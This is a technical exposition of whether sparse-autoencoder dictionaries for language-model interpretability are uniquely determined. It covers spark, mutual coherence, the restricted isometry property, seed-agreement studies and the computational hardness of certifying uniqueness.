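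*COAP 2019 Best Paper Prize*, an announcement in Computational Optimization and Applications, reports tests on 100 matrices, the largest with well over 1,000 columns. Tillmann's solver finished 82 within an hour, compared with 66 and 58 for two leading commercial solvers.

On the other 18 matrices, the bounds were still about 200% apart when time ran out, which by the usual definition of this gap means the upper bound was about three times the lower one. A solver in that position might have found a dependent set of 150 atoms but ruled out only sets smaller than 50. For the running example, this would leave the question about 80 atoms unanswered. The example also has several times as many columns as a 1,000-column matrix, so success on the test set gives little reason to expect a quick answer for it.

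### How much a failed search is worth

If a research group searches its dictionary for a witness and finds none, the strength of this evidence against a witness depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Suppose the group initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a witness exists. If its search would find an existing witness 90% of the time, a failed search should lower that chance to about 9%. If the search would find one only 1% of the time, the chance should fall only to about 49.7%.

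Testing random sets of 80 atoms is unlikely to find any but the smallest dependences. If three particular atoms are dependent, about one random set in 140,000 contains all three, so a computer will soon find one. If the smallest dependence involves ten atoms, only about one set in 2 × 10¹⁷ contains it. If the only dependence involves 80 atoms, the chance of picking that set is one in 6 × 10¹⁶⁹, so a billion failed attempts give almost no evidence that it doesn't exist.

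An exhaustive search over small sets is better, because finding no dependent set proves that none of that size exists. The dictionary has about 1.2 × 10¹³ sets of four atoms, which a large computing cluster could check. If every set is independent, the spark is at least 5, which proves that codes with two active atoms are unique. This is still far short of proving uniqueness for codes with 40 active atoms.

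Heuristics can look for much larger dependences, but it is hard to know how often they miss. The group could test a search by planting a witness in a copy of its dictionary, replacing one atom with a combination of 79 others, and checking whether the search recovers the planted set. A search that fails this test deserves little trust. Passing is encouraging, but training may create dependences that are harder to find than planted ones. If P ≠ NP, every fast deterministic search also misses the witnesses in some dictionaries, and success on planted examples can't rule out that the group's dictionary is one of them.

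With noise, a search always returns the sparse vector v that D shrinks the most among those it tried. If the squared length of Dv is 0.3 times that of v, then δ is at least 0.7. A longer search can only raise this lower bound. The guarantee on codes requires a proof that δ is *at most* some value, so the best result of a search is always an optimistic estimate of how well the dictionary separates codes.

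## What do agreeing or disagreeing training runs show?

Even a proof that the 4,096-atom dictionary has a spark above 80 would not rule out another dictionary that explains the same activations equally well. Researchers usually investigate this by training several autoencoders on the same data from different random starting weights, called seeds, and counting the atoms the resulting dictionaries share. To interpret the results, it helps to know how much data is needed to determine a dictionary uniquely.

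### How much data is enough

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from a 2015 paper by Hillar and Sommer. The theorem requires k times the square of "N choose k" samples, which is about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ in the running example. The number is so large because there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, reduce this to N(k − 1) times "N choose k", plus N. In the running example that is about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ samples. They need far fewer samples because the samples have to cover only N of the possible supports. These can be the N runs of k neighbouring atoms when the atoms are arranged in a circle.

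Suppose a rival dictionary also represents every sample with k atoms. It has only "N choose k" possible supports, so if more than (k − 1) times that many samples come from one original support, at least k of them must share a rival support. If every set of k samples from the original support is linearly independent, these k samples span its whole space, so the k rival atoms must span the same space. Now take one original atom and all the runs of neighbouring atoms that contain it. These runs share only that atom, so the spaces they span intersect in the line along it. It follows by a combinatorial argument that the rival must have an atom on every such line.

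The theorem also allows for noise. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms grows in proportion to it. The theorem restricts only the rival's size. Squires and Ravikumar had warned that a rival that violates the spark condition might still explain the data, but no such rival exists when the data is this rich.

The original dictionary doesn't need to satisfy the full spark condition either. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms: the coordinate directions e₁ to e₅ and the sum e₁ + e₃ + e₅. With k = 2, codes are not unique, because e₁ + e₃ equals the sixth atom minus e₅. But if the data contain enough samples from each pair of neighbours in the circle, only one dictionary explains them, since no two of these pairs together contain all four dependent atoms. A dictionary can therefore be unique even when its codes are not, and the hardness of computing the spark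 does not by itself rule out proving that the dictionary is unique.

Garfinkle and Hillar say that no efficient procedure is known for checking their conditions in general. For a circle of 4,096 atoms, however, the theorem requires independence only within the union of any two runs, and an ordinary computer can check all of these unions, which number about 8.4 million. The much bigger obstacle is the data, because each of the 4,096 supports needs about 10⁹⁸ samples, more than anyone could collect.

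### Sufficient is not necessary

In practice, far less data may be enough. Song and colleagues tested this with 50,000 synthetic samples from a random dictionary of 16 atoms in eight dimensions, with k = 3. Neither theorem covers this experiment. Hillar and Sommer's requires 940,800 samples for these values. Garfinkle and Hillar's requires only 17,936, but at least 1,121 must fall on each chosen support, and 50,000 random samples spread over 560 supports average only about 89 each.

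A TopK autoencoder nearly recovered the true dictionary anyway. After Song and colleagues paired each learned atom with a true one, the mean absolute cosine similarity was 0.97. A standard autoencoder, with a penalty on coefficient size, scored 0.63, but two unrelated random dictionaries would score roughly 0.6. That baseline is high because the pairing picks the best matches and eight dimensions leave little room for 16 atoms to differ.

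The 0.97 is encouraging because it shows that training can find the right dictionary, but it doesn't rule out that another dictionary also fits. The TopK autoencoder also had the right number of atoms and the right k, which nobody knows for a language model. In another experiment, Song and colleagues gave the autoencoder 160 atoms when the true dictionary had 80. Its best atoms still matched the true ones well (0.95), but separate runs matched each other less well (0.77), because several learned atoms could stand for the same true one. With 80 atoms for 800 true features, the match to the truth fell to 0.75 and the match between runs to 0.60.

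### Can an encoder prove that codes are unique?

Song and colleagues' round-trip property, that the encoder returns every k-sparse code unchanged, implies a spark above 2k. But training tests the encoder only on the data. Their language-model experiments used 500 million tokens, while the running example has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports, each with infinitely many codes.

Their formal result replaces the round-trip property with two conditions on training. The autoencoder must reconstruct its training data perfectly, and every k-sparse code must be the encoder's output for some training input. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the second condition on a finite dataset. No finite dataset can even satisfy it, because there are infinitely many codes.

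A more basic problem with the round-trip property is that the encoder in the proof can return the wrong coefficients. It computes the inner product of the activation with every atom and keeps the k largest in absolute value. In the earlier toy example, "red" and "red square" have an inner product of about 0.71, so if an activation consists of one unit of each, the encoder returns about 1.71 for "red" instead of 1. To get every pair right, all the atoms would have to be at right angles to one another, and 768 dimensions have room for only 768 such atoms.

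Letting the encoder learn its own weights, as real SAEs do, doesn't solve this. To recover one atom's coefficient regardless of which other atoms are active, that atom's row of the encoder matrix must have an inner product of 1 with the atom and 0 with every other atom. Such rows exist for all the atoms only if the atoms are linearly independent, which 4,096 vectors in 768 dimensions cannot be. So for k of 2 or more, no standard SAE with more atoms than dimensions has the full round-trip property, even if its dictionary has the largest possible spark. A slower encoder that searches for the sparsest code might have it, but confirming that for every support is the original problem.

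### How often separate runs agree

Since atoms have no natural order, researchers have to match the atoms of two runs before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which quickly finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They apply it once to the decoder vectors and once to the encoder vectors, and count an atom as shared if both pairings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

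Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 atoms on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. The runs shared 42% of their atoms. The 30% overlap mentioned earlier came from a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and a dictionary of 131,000 atoms. When they compared nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched atoms had good explanations, so an atom that makes sense to a human may still depend on the seed. Overlap rose with longer training, but fell as the dictionary grew or as more atoms were active per input.

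Song and colleagues are more optimistic. On Pythia-160M, their TopK autoencoders reached a mean matched similarity of 0.80, where unrelated random dictionaries would score only about 0.14. This result conflicts with the 42% less than it seems to, because the mean can be 0.80 even if many atoms are poorly matched, and it depends only on the decoder vectors. Song and colleagues also used half as many atoms, and for each type of autoencoder they reported the settings that produced the most agreement. Even with those settings, atoms that were active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones, which is a concern if the features that matter for safety are rare.

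The largest experiment of this kind is in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 atoms each on GPT-2, again changing only the seed. The paper estimated how often a close match for each atom appeared in another run, and the average was about 75%. Roughly half of the atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. A single overlap figure therefore combines atoms that appear in nearly every run with atoms that rarely reappear.

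These studies disagree about which autoencoders are most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK highest, but Paulo and Belrose find that autoencoders with a penalty on coefficient size are more stable, as do Gerasimov and colleagues. In the GPT-2 experiments, 0.3% of atoms were unstable with such a penalty, compared with about 10% for TopK at a similar sparsity, but reconstruction with the penalty was noticeably worse. Song and colleagues' standard autoencoder had many rarely active atoms, which lowered its average consistency and may explain part of the disagreement.

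### What disagreement can mean

If two dictionaries both reproduced every activation exactly with k-sparse codes, and differed in more than the order and scale of their atoms, they would prove that the data do not determine the dictionary. Anyone could check this proof quickly. Trained autoencoders never fit exactly, so two runs that reach the same error with different atoms show only that fitting the data to within that error does not determine a dictionary. There may still be a unique dictionary that fits better and that neither run found.

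Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima, which are solutions that small training steps cannot improve even though better ones exist. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Two features lie at right angles, only one is active at a time, and the autoencoder has two atoms. The best solution gives each feature its own atom and has no error. But suppose one encoder unit responds equally to both features and the other never responds. The lowest-error decoder then points the first atom halfway between the features. With that decoder, small changes to the first unit's weights don't reduce the error. The second unit receives no training signal because it is never active, so training can stay stuck there.

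Another seed might reach the correct solution. The two runs would then learn completely different atoms, even though only one dictionary fits the data. So disagreement between runs does not imply two equally good dictionaries.

It is less clear how much of the disagreement in real SAEs has this cause. The theory of Tang and colleagues mainly covers data in which almost no input has more than one active feature, and it does not predict how often training gets stuck. They also show that an autoencoder with more atoms than true features can reach zero error without recovering any of those features. In that case, the runs would disagree because the data and the objective allow several answers.

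Training runs may also disagree because they used too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the atoms strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is little evidence that the dictionary has stopped changing.

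Ghosh and colleagues also prove that runs on a full dataset and on a random fraction of it will agree in the limit of unlimited data. The proof assumes, among other things, that training approaches the best possible solution and that all the best solutions have the same atoms. If two runs on plenty of data disagree, at least one assumption is false, but the disagreement does not show which.

The strongest evidence of real ambiguity is Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable atoms rarely reappear individually, but together occupy a lower-dimensional region of the activation space that is almost the same in every run. The runs seem to find the same region and divide it differently. To test this explanation, the researchers built a synthetic dictionary in 32 dimensions with 80 ordinary atoms and 20 atoms crowded into a single plane. Separate runs recovered the ordinary atoms almost every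 time, while atoms in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this synthetic dictionary is at most 3. The crowding that makes its codes ambiguous also seems to make its atoms hard to reproduce. More training is unlikely to fix this ambiguity, and in the GPT-2 experiments the share of unstable atoms levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues add that other mechanisms may explain some of the unstable atoms. They also found that removing these atoms has little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, so for many purposes the ambiguity may not matter much.

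### What agreement can mean

Training with a new seed is in effect a search for a rival dictionary, and when the runs agree, the search has not found one. As with a failed search for a witness, the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a rival if one existed. The runs normally share data, architecture and training objective, so they may all miss the same rivals.

Separately trained autoencoders sometimes have the same starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another group had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the group's positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

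Runs with different seeds can also converge on the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained ten autoencoders on synthetic data from a known dictionary of 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, where some atoms were much more common than others. The standard TopK-style runs had an average similarity of 0.572 to one another, but only 0.479 to the true dictionary. If their errors had been independent, the runs would have resembled the true dictionary more than they resembled one another, so they must have shared some errors.

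Wang and colleagues' own design, which forces the atoms into a fixed order, showed the opposite pattern, with runs agreeing less with each other (0.664) than with the truth (0.814). This is about what independent errors would produce, since 0.814 squared is 0.66. Song and colleagues suggest that agreement between runs can serve as a practical lower bound on agreement with the truth. That held in their synthetic experiments and for the ordered design, but not for the standard autoencoders. For a real language model there is no true dictionary to compare with, so nobody can directly check whether the bound holds.

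Agreement between runs is still informative. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, most of the stable atoms disappeared. The stable atoms must therefore reflect some structure that GPT-2 acquired in training. But that structure might consist of common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. In the coloured-shapes example, the pressure for sparsity could lead every seed to the same nine combined atoms, and the runs would agree perfectly.

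Experiments by Leask and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in practice. They varied the size of the dictionary instead of the seed, training eight autoencoders on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 atoms. The atoms that improved a smaller autoencoder when added to it were mostly those whose closest counterpart in it had a similarity below 0.7. There were 657 such atoms in the step from 768 to 1,536 atoms. Adding an atom with a closer counterpart usually made reconstruction worse, because the autoencoder then represented the same thing twice.

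Some of the atoms with close counterparts resembled several atoms of the smaller dictionary at once, which suggested they were combinations. The autoencoder that split "Einstein" into pieces supports this. It had 2,304 atoms, with about four active at a time, and explained 55% of the variance in the 49,152 atoms it was trained on. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

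These results do not contradict dictionary uniqueness in the strict sense, because N changes between the dictionaries. They do show that agreement between seeds can establish little about canonical features. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier work, including the study by Leask and colleagues, had found that GPT-2 autoencoders of this penalised type share more than 90% of their atoms across seeds. An auditor who retrained such an autoencoder at a single size would find it highly reproducible, but could not tell from those runs that a larger one adds new atoms and merges some of the old ones.

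## How much uniqueness can a fast check guarantee?

A proof that codes are unique has to come from the dictionary itself, not from retraining or a failed search for a witness. The simplest proof uses only the angles between pairs of atoms, which a laptop can compute for 4,096 atoms in seconds. It proves uniqueness only for codes with very few active atoms.

### Mutual coherence

The *mutual coherence* (μ) of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two of its atoms, and it gives a lower bound on the spark.

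Scale every atom to length 1 and suppose that p atoms are linearly dependent, so v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + vₚdₚ = 0. Number them so that v₁ is the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product of this equation with d₁ gives v₁ plus p − 1 other terms, and the total must be zero. Each of the other terms is at most μ|v₁| in size, so they can cancel v₁ only if (p − 1)μ is at least 1. Every dependent set therefore has at least 1 + 1/μ atoms, which means

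spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ

Codes are unique when the spark exceeds 2k, which holds whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. For example, if no two atoms have a cosine above 0.1, every code with up to five active atoms is unique. Tropp (2010), in *The Sparsity Gap*, credits Donoho and Huo with this result for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases, and Gribonval and Nielsen with the extension to all dictionaries.

Coherence also gives a guarantee that tolerates noise. Iouditski and Nemirovski (2008), in *On Verifiable Sufficient Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery via ℓ1 Minimization*, note that a dictionary with coherence μ has the RIP at sparsity s with δ = (s − 1)μ. This guarantee stops being useful at a smaller s than the noiseless one, because δ has to stay well below 1.

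### What coherence can certify at 768 by 4,096

The *Welch bound* limits how close to perpendicular 4,096 unit-length atoms can be in 768 dimensions. The table of all their inner products has 1s on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to 4,096, and at most 768 of them are nonzero. The squares of the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. That total is smallest, at about 21,845, when the 768 eigenvalues are equal. The diagonal accounts for 4,096 of it, which leaves at least 17,749 spread over the 16.8 million other entries. The average squared cosine between different atoms is therefore at least 0.00106, and the largest cosine is at least 0.0325 in absolute value.

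Even a dictionary that met the bound exactly would be certified only up to k = 15, but the SAE in the running example uses k = 40. Certifying k = 40 requires a coherence below 1/79, or about 0.0127. By the Welch bound, 4,096 atoms need at least 2,474 dimensions to have coherence that low.

In most dictionaries, the largest cosine between two atoms is much higher than the Welch bound. If the atoms are random Gaussian vectors, a typical cosine is about 0.036, but the largest of the 8.4 million pairwise cosines is usually around 0.19. A single pair of similar atoms raises the maximum further.

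| Dictionary | μ | Largest k with unique codes certified | Largest k certified with δ ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the Welch bound | 0.0325 | 15 | 8 |
| Random Gaussian | about 0.19 | 3 (2 if μ reaches 0.2) | 1 |
| Any dictionary with one pair at cosine 0.9 | at least 0.9 | 1 | none |

These numbers may be far below the true limits, since a spark of 769 would make codes unique up to k = 384. They are still higher than brute force could prove. For the random dictionary, one pass over the pairs of atoms proves that all 6.5 × 10¹⁸ sets of six atoms are independent, without testing each set.

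No proof that uses μ alone could certify a much larger k. Tropp's example is a dictionary of spikes (the coordinate directions) and sine waves with complex entries. In 784 dimensions its coherence is 1/28, which certifies k = 14. But the Dirac comb equals both a sum of 28 spikes and a sum of 28 sine waves, so codes are no longer unique by k = 28.

Coherence can guarantee more if the guarantee has to cover only almost every activation instead of all of them. Two supports can produce a few of the same activations even though nearly all the activations built from one cannot be built from the other. Tropp uses this to show that, when the coefficients come from a continuous distribution, an alternative code must usually reuse many of the original atoms. For a dictionary at the Welch bound, the theorem implies that, for almost every activation built from 40 independent atoms, any other 40-atom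 code must reuse at least 39 of them. For a random dictionary with μ = 0.19, it rules out all alternatives only up to k = 5. These results also assume exact reconstruction. With a typical reconstruction error of 0.4, an activation is ambiguous even if it is only near one that both supports can produce, and this is no longer rare.

### Linear and semidefinite programs

Coherence depends only on the worst pair of atoms. The Babel function is a finer measure that adds up each atom's r largest cosines with other atoms and takes the highest total over all atoms. If that total is below 1 for r = 2k − 1, the proof above still works. But the gain is small for a random dictionary of this shape. The nine largest cosines of a typical atom already sum to more than 1, so the Babel function can't certify k = 5.

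Iouditski (also spelled Juditsky) and Nemirovski developed a stronger test. It builds on a standard method for finding sparse codes, which chooses the code whose coefficients have the smallest total absolute value. If this method recovers every k-sparse code, then k-sparse codes are unique, because two codes for the same activation would each need a smaller total than the other. The method succeeds exactly when, for every nonzero v with Dv = 0, the k largest entries of v in absolute value make up less than half of its total absolute value. A witness always breaks this rule because it has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the k largest make up at least half.

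Checking the rule directly is hard, but we can check a condition that implies it. Let W be any matrix that estimates all 4,096 coefficients from an activation, as the linear part of an SAE's encoder does. Its errors are the entries of E = I − WD, where I is the identity matrix. Column j lists the errors in all 4,096 estimates when the activation is atom j alone. If Dv = 0, then Ev = v, so v is a combination of the columns of E, weighted by the entries of v. Therefore, if the absolute values of the k largest errors in every column sum to less than 1/2, the k largest entries of v make up less than half of its total absolute value, and codes are unique.

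Finding the W with the smallest worst column is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The resulting W is the certificate, and anyone can check it by multiplying two matrices and sorting the columns. Choosing W = Dᵀ/(1 + μ) reproduces the coherence bound, so the best W never gives a weaker bound. The full program for the running example has about 3.1 million unknowns. Iouditski and Nemirovski describe a more conservative version that needs less computation, which here would require solving 4,096 programs with 768 unknowns each.

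d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui (2008), in *Testing the Nullspace Property using Semidefinite Programming*, bound the same quantity differently. They rewrite the search for the worst v as a search over matrices, then drop the one constraint that makes it hard. Dropping a constraint can only raise the maximum, so a result below 1/2 is still a proof.

The researchers compared the two tests on 600 small matrices with 40 columns. For Gaussian matrices with 20 rows, both typically certified k = 2, although random matrices of that shape have unique codes up to k = 10. With 32 rows, both reached k = 4, where the true limit is 16. The semidefinite bound was tighter in 563 of the 600 cases, but by at most 0.04, which was never enough to certify one more active atom for the typical Gaussian matrix. The semidefinite test also takes far more computation. The researchers' code handled 500 columns, slowly, and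 the computation grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of columns, so 4,096 columns would take about 4,500 times as much.

More computing power would not remove either test's limit. Iouditski and Nemirovski prove that theirs can't certify more than 2√(2M) active atoms unless the matrix is nearly square. For M = 768 that limit is 78, which doesn't rule out k = 40. d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui show that, if there are at least twice as many atoms as dimensions, their test fails once k reaches √(2M), or about 39.2, so it can't certify k = 40.

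With 4,096 atoms the limit is much lower, again 15. D sends a 3,328-dimensional space of vectors to zero, and E has to leave each of those vectors unchanged, so the errors in E can't all be tiny. Even if they are spread as evenly as possible, each is about 0.0315, and sixteen of them sum to 0.504, just over the 1/2 allowed. Extending d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui's construction to all 4,096 atoms gives the same 0.504 for the semidefinite test. For a dictionary of this shape, the programs can improve on coherence when the atoms are unevenly spread, but they can't beat the best case for coherence.

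All these limits grow only as the square root of M. *Average-case hardness of RIP certification* (Wang, Berthet and Plan, 2016) gives evidence that the obstacle is not specific to these methods.

SAE coefficients are usually zero or positive. In *Verifiable conditions of ℓ1-recovery for sparse signals with sign restrictions*, Juditsky, Kılınç Karzan and Nemirovski (2009) adapt the linear-programming approach to this case. Even with this restriction, codes are not unique at k = 2 if the dictionary contains an atom and its exact opposite, because one unit of each produces the zero activation, and so does using no atoms.

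### How coherent are real dictionaries?

Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work that found many nearly opposite pairs of atoms in trained SAEs. They attribute these pairs to the ban on negative coefficients, since a direction that matters with both signs then needs two atoms. Such a pair has an absolute cosine close to 1, so the coherence check can guarantee uniqueness for k = 1 at most, however well spread the other atoms are.

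Their measurements also give a lower bound on the coherence of an SAE with the same dimensions as the running example. For their standard TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M, they estimated the overlap within sets of 80 atoms that the encoder favours for the same input. The overlap averaged 0.183, so the average squared cosine within these sets is about 0.183/79, or 0.0023, and at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.048 or more. That alone lowers the certifiable k from 15 to 10, and the largest cosine in the whole dictionary is probably much higher.

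Other researchers have summarized coherence for different purposes, in ways that can't certify uniqueness. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses the *average* absolute cosine between atoms to judge whether an SAE has the right number of active atoms. In toy models the average was lowest at the true number, so it may help guide training. But one pair of near-duplicates among 4,096 atoms raises the average by only about one ten-millionth, while it cuts the certified k to 1.

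*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) does measure the maximum, for an SAE trained on a model's reasoning. It reports that the number of active atoms is well within a theoretical limit of c/μ, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify the universal constant c. In the uniqueness proof above, c is roughly 1/2. A random dictionary with μ = 0.19 would satisfy the limit at k = 40 only if c were greater than 7.6.

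In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa and colleagues measured the Babel function on SAEs trained on large vision models. They compared standard SAEs with their own design, which picks atoms one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. The standard SAEs had well-spread dictionaries, but their encoders often chose overlapping atoms. The new design's dictionaries were more coherent overall, yet the atoms active together on a given input overlapped less. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same contrast. A certificate for the whole dictionary can therefore be pessimistic for a model that rarely combines its similar atoms, though this doesn't settle whether tests on observed combinations can replace the certificate.

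### Checking the dictionary after training

Squires and Ravikumar recommend testing the decoder's spark after training, which avoids the heavy computation of enforcing a high spark during training. This test would rely on bounds like the one from coherence.

Passing the check would guarantee uniqueness only for models that the theorem covers, and the theorem requires more than a high spark. Activations must equal the dictionary times a k-sparse code, with no noise. The distribution of codes must also give nonzero probability to every combination of k atoms, including those that may never occur in real text. Inspecting the decoder can't establish either condition. The theorem also concerns the full distribution of activations, not a finite sample.

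With coherence as the lower bound, the check can't succeed at k = 40 for any dictionary with 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms. It could in principle succeed for an SAE with far fewer active atoms or a model with much wider activations, if training also kept pairs of similar or opposite atoms out of the dictionary.

### When the certificate fails

A failed certificate is not evidence of a witness. A random Gaussian dictionary has the largest possible spark, 769, with probability 1, but coherence certifies only two or three active atoms. Tilting one atom until its cosine with another is 0.9 lowers the certified k to 1, although the spark almost surely stays at 769.

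The programs can also return a negative result by finding a vector v with Dv = 0 whose k largest entries, in absolute value, make up more than half of its total. This happened in six of d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui's experiments. Such a vector proves that minimising the total absolute value sometimes picks the wrong code. It doesn't show that a second k-sparse code exists unless v has at most 2k nonzero entries.

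High coherence is still a real defect for anyone who cares about noisy codes. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.9, replacing one unit of the first with one unit of the second moves the activation by only about 0.45. The SAE's typical error can hide a gap of up to 0.8, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two atoms. The pair is a near-witness with two nonzero entries, and it proves that δ is at least 0.9.

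Failing the coherence check at k = 40, though, gives no information about exact uniqueness, because every dictionary of this shape fails it, even those with a spark of 769.

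## Is a typical dictionary easier to certify than the worst one?

The hardness theorems concern the worst possible dictionaries, such as one that encodes a clique problem. Training isn't designed to encode such a problem in an autoencoder's weights, so a trained dictionary could be much easier to check. Computer scientists often study this possibility with random inputs. For dictionaries, the random input is usually a *Gaussian* dictionary, whose entries are drawn independently from a bell curve.

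Whether a typical dictionary of this kind has the property we want is a different question from whether anyone can prove that a particular one has it. Large Gaussian dictionaries have the RIP over a wide range of sparsities, but proving this for a particular one seems to take an impractical amount of computation over most of that range. The theory describes the running example rather badly because the example is so small.

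### What a typical random dictionary has

A Gaussian dictionary with 768 dimensions almost surely has a spark of 769, because 768 atoms are linearly dependent only if their determinant is exactly zero, which has probability zero under a continuous distribution. As Lu points out, this gives the RIP only with some unspecified δ below 1, whereas applications need a particular value, such as 0.1.

To get a particular value of δ, mathematicians bound the probability that a given set of s atoms fails to meet it, then multiply by the number of such sets. For large matrices, this *union bound* works as long as s is at most a small multiple of δ²M/log N.

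For a 768 by 4,096 Gaussian matrix, the union bound stops guaranteeing the left-hand inequality of the RIP, the one that uniqueness needs, when s reaches 42. The running example needs s = 80. By a standard estimate, the chance that a given set of s atoms shrinks some vector to less than 1 − √(s/M) − t times its length is at most e^(−Mt²/2). There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets of 40 atoms, so t has to be at least 0.76 for the bound to cover them all. Since √(40/768) is 0.23, the guaranteed factor at s = 40 is only about 0.01. *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with looser constants, which would need more than 580,000 dimensions for s = 80 and δ = 0.5.

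In a typical Gaussian dictionary of this size, the full RIP fails at s = 80, so there is no RIP to certify. The failed union bound doesn't prove this by itself, but a counterexample does. If we take one atom and the 79 others that overlap with it most, reversing signs where necessary, some combination of these 80 atoms has about 2.3 times the squared length of its coefficient vector. The RIP allows less than 2, whatever the value of δ.

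Too much stretching doesn't threaten uniqueness, though, so only the left-hand inequality is needed. For that inequality alone, we can use a sharper estimate of how rarely a set of atoms shrinks a vector almost to nothing. Combined with the same count of sets, this estimate implies that, with a probability of at least 98%, every combination of 80 atoms keeps at least 3.5% of its squared length. Two codes that both reproduce an activation to within ε can then differ by at most about 11ε. A typical SAE error is 0.4 times the activation's length, so the bound is more than four times that length and has little practical use.

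### What an average-case certifier must do

Someone who generates a Gaussian dictionary can be confident that its codes are unique without examining it, because they know how the numbers were generated. An auditor who receives the same numbers in a file has to test the matrix itself, because the sender may have altered an atom.

Wang, Berthet and Plan define an average-case certifier as a test that never approves a matrix lacking the RIP and approves at least two thirds of random matrices once they are large enough. The second condition excludes a test that rejects every matrix, which would meet the first condition but be useless. Their results don't depend on the exact fraction.

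Such a certifier could also be used to produce good matrices, by drawing random ones until one passed. With a success rate of two thirds, this would take 1.5 draws on average. The equivalent for an SAE is retraining with new seeds until a dictionary passes, but this helps only if a reasonable share of *trained* dictionaries pass.

Coherence is an average-case certifier of the RIP for s up to roughly δ√(M/log N), while Gaussian matrices typically have the RIP for s up to about δ²M/log N. Wang and colleagues asked whether a fast certifier could work for values of s between these limits, and concluded that it probably can't.

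The argument relies on the *planted clique* problem and its relatives. Someone tosses a coin for each pair of vertices in a graph to decide whether to join them, and then may secretly add every missing edge within some group, making it a clique. The task is to detect whether they did. The largest clique that arises by chance among n vertices has about 2 log₂ n vertices, or about 40 for a million vertices, so a larger planted clique is detectable in principle. But all known polynomial-time algorithms work only when the clique has on the order of √n vertices, which means hundreds in a graph of a million.

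Wang and colleagues make the weaker assumption that fast algorithms can't detect a planted group with unusually many edges, even if it isn't a full clique. Their result would still hold if someone found an algorithm that exploits some special feature of cliques. In outline, the reduction takes two random groups of vertices and builds a matrix with a row for each vertex in the first and a column for each vertex in the second. An edge becomes a draw from the upper half of the chosen distribution, and a missing edge becomes a draw from the lower half. If the graph is purely random, so is the matrix, and a certifier should usually approve it. If the graph contains a dense group, some columns have too many high entries in the same rows. The sum of those columns is then longer than the RIP allows, so the certifier has to reject the matrix. A fast certifier would therefore detect the dense group.

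The proof works for any distribution without heavy tails, not just the Gaussian. But it needs a δ that shrinks towards zero as the matrices grow, so a fast certifier for a fixed δ such as 0.5 could still have existed. Some algorithms also solve the planted problem in about N^(log N) steps, so the reduction can't show that certification takes longer than that.

*Hidden Cliques and the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property* (Koiran and Zouzias, 2012) had already used hidden cliques to prove a worst-case result covering larger errors than Weed's theorem. If nobody can quickly certify that most random graphs lack a clique somewhat smaller than √n, then no fast method can approximate the best δ to within any constant factor on all matrices. Under a similar assumption, *From Reverse Detection–Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation* (2026) proves that the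 worst error factor must grow without limit as the sparsity increases.

### Hiding a near-witness in a random dictionary

For fixed δ, Ding and colleagues plant a near-witness in the dictionary. Before scaling, each row of an ordinary Gaussian dictionary has variance 1 in every direction. To plant the near-witness, they choose a random coefficient vector x with about s/2 nonzero entries, equal in size with random signs, and reduce the variance of every row in the direction of x. For δ = 0.5, the variance falls to about a sixth. The dictionary then shrinks the squared length of x to about a sixth of its original value, but the RIP requires it to keep at least half.

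A certifier must reject the planted dictionary and should usually approve the ordinary one, so it can tell the two apart. If no fast algorithm can do that, no fast certifier exists. The planted-witness test for search methods applies similar reasoning in practice.

Nobody can currently prove that the two kinds of dictionary are hard to tell apart, even assuming P ≠ NP. Researchers instead prove that a restricted class of methods fails, namely those that compute a polynomial in the entries of the matrix and compare the result with a threshold. For example, the sum of the fourth powers of all the inner products between atoms is a polynomial of degree 8. A polynomial succeeds if the gap between its average values on the two kinds of dictionary is much larger than its random fluctuations.

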